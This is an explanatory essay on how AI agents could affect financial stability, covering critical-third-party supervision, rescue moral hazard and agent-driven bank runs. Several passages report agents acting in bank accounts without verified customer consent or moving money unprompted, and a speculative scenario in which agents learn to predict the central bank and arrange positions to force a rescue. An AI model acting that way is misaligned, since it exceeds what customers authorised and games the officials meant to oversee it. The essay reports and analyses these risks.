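Financial regulators have begun to supervise technology companies whose failure could affect many banks at once. The UK's rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but bind a company only after the Treasury designates it as a critical third party, according to Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026). The Treasury applies this designation to companies whose failure could "threaten the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system".

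The UK's first four designations of critical third parties took effect on 13 July 2026 and covered units of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle (FCA, *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury*, 2026). In November the Treasury added five more companies, including BlackRock and Bloomberg, for a total of nine (Wraight, *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties*, 2026). The European Union has designated 19 companies under its Digital Operational Resilience Act. National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* lists IBM, Orange and the London Stock Exchange Group among them.

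A designated company in the UK must assess its own resilience every year, test itself against scenarios and rehearse its response to incidents. Regulators also review it annually. Reed and colleagues expect all the major suppliers of AI models to become candidates for designation once British finance depends on them. The scenario tests could then include the sudden loss of a model that thousands of agents use. Agents outside finance would also benefit if the supplier improved the service that all its customers share.

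These rules provide for supervision but not for rescue. No regulator has promised to supply computing power or a substitute service if one of these companies fails, and the banks remain responsible for their own contingency plans, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*. Reed and colleagues also expect the governments of foreign suppliers to object. Reed and colleagues doubt that regulators have the expertise to spot risks to the whole system, and suggest requiring the AI providers to do that analysis. Providers know their models best, but this would be another case of companies policing themselves.

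### The cost of an expected rescue

People who expect a rescue take more risk. Suppose a fund can make a bet that gains $10 million nine times out of ten and otherwise loses $100 million. The bet loses $1 million on average, so a sensible fund declines it. If the fund expects emergency bond purchases to halve any loss, it expects to gain $4 million on average, and taxpayers or the central bank may bear the other half of the loss.

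Brunnermeier thinks nobody would believe a central bank that tried to prevent this by promising never to help. Officials have to decide so quickly, and with so little information, that they can't reliably tell a bank that is short of cash from one that is insolvent. They intervened in 2008, and again when Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023. Governments have therefore tried to limit banks' risks beforehand with increasingly detailed rules. Banks look for gaps in those rules, and some of the risk moves to firms that regulators can't see as clearly.

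Even this counterweight may be weakening. In June 2026, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned that US regulators' recent moves to weaken bank regulation and supervision could increase risks, according to PYMNTS's *Fed’s Barr Warns Bank Deregulation Threatens Financial Stability* (2026).

A public reserve for agent failures would create the same temptation. Suppose a company has a 5 percent chance each year of an outage that would cost it $300,000, and a private backup costs $10,000 a year. The expected loss is $15,000, so the backup is worth buying. If the company expects the reserve to cover 80 percent of the damage, its own expected loss falls to $3,000 and it cancels the backup. When an outage hits many companies at once, all those that cancelled their backups need the reserve on the same day.

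A partial remedy, based on Bagehot's high interest rate, is to charge a lot for emergency capacity. The operator of the reserve could also admit only companies that had tested their own fallback within the past year. Somebody would have to check those tests, as bank supervisors check banks, but an open agent ecosystem has no supervisor. A reserve open to anyone without inspection would attract the owners who had prepared least, a problem insurance pools also have.

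### Bank runs by agents

Agents could make the original lender of last resort less effective too. Silicon Valley Bank lost $42 billion in deposits on 9 March 2023, and its customers were trying to withdraw another $100 billion the next morning, when regulators closed it. Its soundness depended on whether its bonds were valued at their market price or at what they would eventually repay. It had also pledged too little collateral to the Federal Reserve and couldn't move more there in time.

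On 16 November 2026, in a speech on *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, Barr (2026) warned that the next run could be faster still. Agents might notice a better interest rate or a sign of trouble and move customers' money without waiting for instructions, "potentially accelerating runs that unfold in minutes". In the speech, which Charles (2026) quotes in *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*, Barr also said that major banks have found agents trying to act in customers' accounts when the bank couldn't verify that the customer had agreed.

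Six weeks earlier, Crosman (2026) had reported in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say* that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia made such runs unlikely any time soon. Inertia seems the weaker defence, because a customer who never compares interest rates needs to instruct an agent to do it only once. The technical hurdles may last longer. For example, a bank can require customers to confirm large transfers themselves. But if it adds this requirement during a scare, customers may take the delay as evidence that the bank is in trouble.

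Deposit insurance wouldn't stop all of these withdrawals. It removes the fear of losing money, but an agent may move an insured deposit because another bank pays more. On $20,000, an extra half a percentage point of interest is worth $100 a year. If a million customers' agents made that switch in one afternoon, the bank would lose $20 billion in deposits, even if nobody doubted that it was sound.

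A central bank can still create money faster than agents can withdraw it, but it loses the time to decide whom to lend to. An earlier proposal by Barr would help. According to American Banker's *Fed's Barr says supervisors need more data on deposit flows*, Barr favoured making large banks pledge assets worth 40 percent of their uninsured deposits to the Federal Reserve in advance, and small banks 25 percent. A large bank with $100 billion in uninsured deposits could then borrow about $40 billion at once. If agents withdrew $60 billion within an hour, the bank would have to find the other $20 billion itself.

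Whether agents would all run together is uncertain. The ECB describes an experiment in which AI agents acted as investors in a fund and each decided whether to withdraw, knowing that withdrawals by others could hurt those who stayed. According to Brunnermeier, simple programs that learned by trial and error coordinated more than language models, which behaved in varied and unpredictable ways. That makes a unanimous run by language-model agents somewhat less likely, but it also makes their behaviour harder for a central bank to plan for.

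Brunnermeier worries that agents will learn to predict the central bank. They can train on its speeches, minutes and past rescues, while officials may be unable to read the agents' strategies. Agents could then arrange their positions to force a rescue, even if the underlying problem is insolvency, and officials might realise this only afterwards. Brunnermeier presents this as a speculative scenario to prepare for, and there is no known case of it yet.

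Central banks have traditionally discouraged such bets by staying vague about whom they would save, a policy known as constructive ambiguity. If agents can work out hidden rules, as Brunnermeier expects, the central bank would have to decide partly at random. In the example of the fund, the bet becomes profitable once the chance of a rescue exceeds 20 percent. To deter it, the central bank would have to refuse help at least four times out of five, including when refusal might bring down other firms. A central bank that can't keep a promise never to intervene would probably also struggle to refuse that often.

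Brunnermeier also recommends strict, simple rules, though he admits they penalise good risks along with bad ones. Collateral pledged in advance comes close to such a rule. Everyone knows how much the bank can borrow, so agents have little to predict and no official to outmanoeuvre, at least until the bank has borrowed that much and asks for more.
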